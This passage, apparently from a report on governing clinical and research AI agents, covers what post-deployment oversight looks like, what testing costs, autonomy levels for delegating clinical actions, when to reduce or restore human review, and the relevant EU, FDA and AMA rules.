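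Researchers rarely describe continuing oversight once a system is in use. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of 78 studies, found that oversight after deployment, incident reporting and records of model updates were almost entirely absent. However, only nine of them involved real clinical use, so most had no deployment to oversee. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and often in radiology.

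*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that none of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. This is weak evidence, because the article doesn't identify the review behind the figure, and a hospital may oversee a system without describing how in a paper. Any lack of oversight may partly reflect the advice available to hospitals. Evans (2026) found that none of the reviewed frameworks for clinical decision support suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after release.

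### What a governance programme costs

Shah and colleagues reported what it took to test Hyperscribe, an agent that writes clinical notes. Their figures are useful even though Hyperscribe doesn't analyse data. Twenty clinicians worked through 823 cases. For each case, two clinicians separately compared several of the agent's outputs, then each wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the agent's output.

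The work took 919 clinician hours over five months, including training. The article puts the cost of a clinician's rubric at about $29.50 for just under 18 minutes of work, which implies $100 an hour and about $92,000 for all the clinicians' time. Computing cost much less, about $25,000 for seven versions of the agent, or roughly $3,600 per version.

Most of that expense comes at the start, because the team can reuse the rubrics for each new version. A language model can write a rubric for about two cents, but the test might then miss the same problems the model misses.

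Four of the article's nine authors work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. The programme measured the agent's notes but not how well clinicians checked them, so a seeded-error test would cost extra. A small research group could start with much less, such as ten hours of an analyst's time for the 100 screens and perhaps several times that to prepare them. It can also reuse the screens with a different analyst.

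### How to reduce review as evidence accumulates

A team that has measured both the agent and the reviewer can decide where to check less. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for AI in patient care that makes each reduction explicit:

| Level | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Provide information |
| A1 | Give advice |
| A2 | Prepare an action, which a human must authorise in each case |
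| A3 | Carry out actions within set limits, without authorisation in each case |
| A4 | Manage care and adapt over time |

Liu and Liu's levels describe what an agent may do without permission, while VITAL's scores for A measure what it could do if its controls failed. AstraZeneca's agent can therefore score 8 out of 10 on VITAL's scale even though people approve its main decisions.

The most important boundaries on Liu and Liu's scale are between A1 and A2, where the AI starts preparing actions that a computer can carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it no longer needs a human's permission each time. The level applies to a particular task and action, so an analysis agent could be at A3 for repairing a broken file path and at A2 for defining a cohort. Liu and Liu also stress that more autonomy is optional, and a team may have good reasons to keep a decision at A1 or A2 permanently.

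Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list and reduces oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI moves from A2 to A3 after the 100th patient.

If the physician finds no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, or above 4 percent if she notices only 70 percent of the bad ones. A team therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewer catches before using a clean record to justify fewer checks.

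Evidence builds up much more slowly in research analysis. A group that runs ten studies in a year and finds no wrong cohorts can rule out only error rates above about 26 percent, or above about 37 percent if its reviewer catches 70 percent of errors. That gives the group little basis for removing the cohort gate. It can more safely reduce checks on small, frequent choices, such as converting laboratory units, because it will collect hundreds of examples and software can check most of them.

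*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement surgery, describes running a tool alongside normal care, without letting it influence decisions, before surgeons use it. A research team could similarly have an agent repeat studies that the team's analysts are doing, then compare the cohorts. The differences would show where the agent goes wrong and provide realistic errors for the next seeded-error test.

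Once the team stops checking every case, it should keep checking a random sample. Otherwise it can't tell if the agent gets worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* also recommends deciding in advance what would trigger retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool. For an analysis agent, a single wrong drug table in the sample could be enough to require approval of every source table again.

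### When to bring full review back

Evidence about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. In the Hyperscribe tests, the median score stayed between 83 and 84 percent through three rounds of changes to the instructions and software structure. The next version used newer language models, and the median rose to 94.7 percent. A later version sent simpler steps to smaller, cheaper models, and the median barely changed, at 94.8 percent. The team could not have predicted the size of either effect just from knowing that the models had changed. A new model could also make an agent worse at one kind of choice just as suddenly.

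Burugupalli and colleagues list changes that can require new validation of AstraZeneca's analysis agent, including material changes to the model, prompts, data sources, cohort logic, analytical tools, access permissions and intended use. After any of these, the team running the heart failure study could restore full approval, rerun the agent on finished studies with known results, and relax the checks again only if it still performs well. Moving the patient counts from the approval screen to another page would justify testing the reviewer again, but a new colour scheme wouldn't justify any retesting.

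Performance can also change when nobody has changed the agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems as causes. If a hospital starts recording withheld doses in a different table, the agent's approved query may run as before but select the wrong patients. The data analyst is most likely to hear about such a change, so the team should make it her job to report it.

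### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require a seeded-error test.

Article 14 usually won't apply to an agent that analyses old records for a journal article. The high-risk category covers certain medical devices and a list of specific uses, such as emergency triage, and retrospective research isn't on that list. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption may not cover a hospital's use of a general commercial agent, because the developer didn't build the agent only for research. If the study produces a prediction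 model that doctors use on patients, that model may count as a medical device and fall under the high-risk rules.

Under the Act's original schedule, these rules would apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A team that may fall under the rules should check which dates are in force.

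In the United States, a regulation called Part 11 applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, including many in drug trials. Under Part 11, an electronic signature must show who signed, when, and what the signature means, such as "review" or "approval". A signature can meet this requirement even if the reviewer approved a wrong cohort after three seconds.

### What regulators and doctors advise

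The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have jointly published principles for using AI in drug development. They are non-binding guidance, and can apply to research analysis when a company uses the results to support a medicine. According to Burugupalli and colleagues, the principles support defining exactly what the AI is for, matching the amount of validation to the risk, monitoring the system and controlling changes to it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asked companies to show that an AI model is credible for its purpose if its output supports a regulatory decision. A hospital group that studies readmissions for its own use doesn't have to follow either document, but might need this kind of evidence if a drug company later wanted to submit the findings.

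Burugupalli and colleagues found that existing standards and guidance, including the FDA and EMA principles, don't yet specify minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy or reconstructing its steps. A team that follows the guidance may therefore still have to decide for itself how to test an approval gate.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a governance framework for AI agents in October 2026. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, its central principle is that an agent must earn clinical authority through evidence. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, notes that industry groups are producing such guidance without federal regulation in place. Later that month, the AMA set out who it thinks should be responsible when AI in patient care fails, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when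 clinical AI goes wrong?*. Both documents concern clinical care, so they apply to research analysis only by analogy. A cardiologist who approves a cohort should still ask her hospital, before the run, what her approval makes her responsible for.
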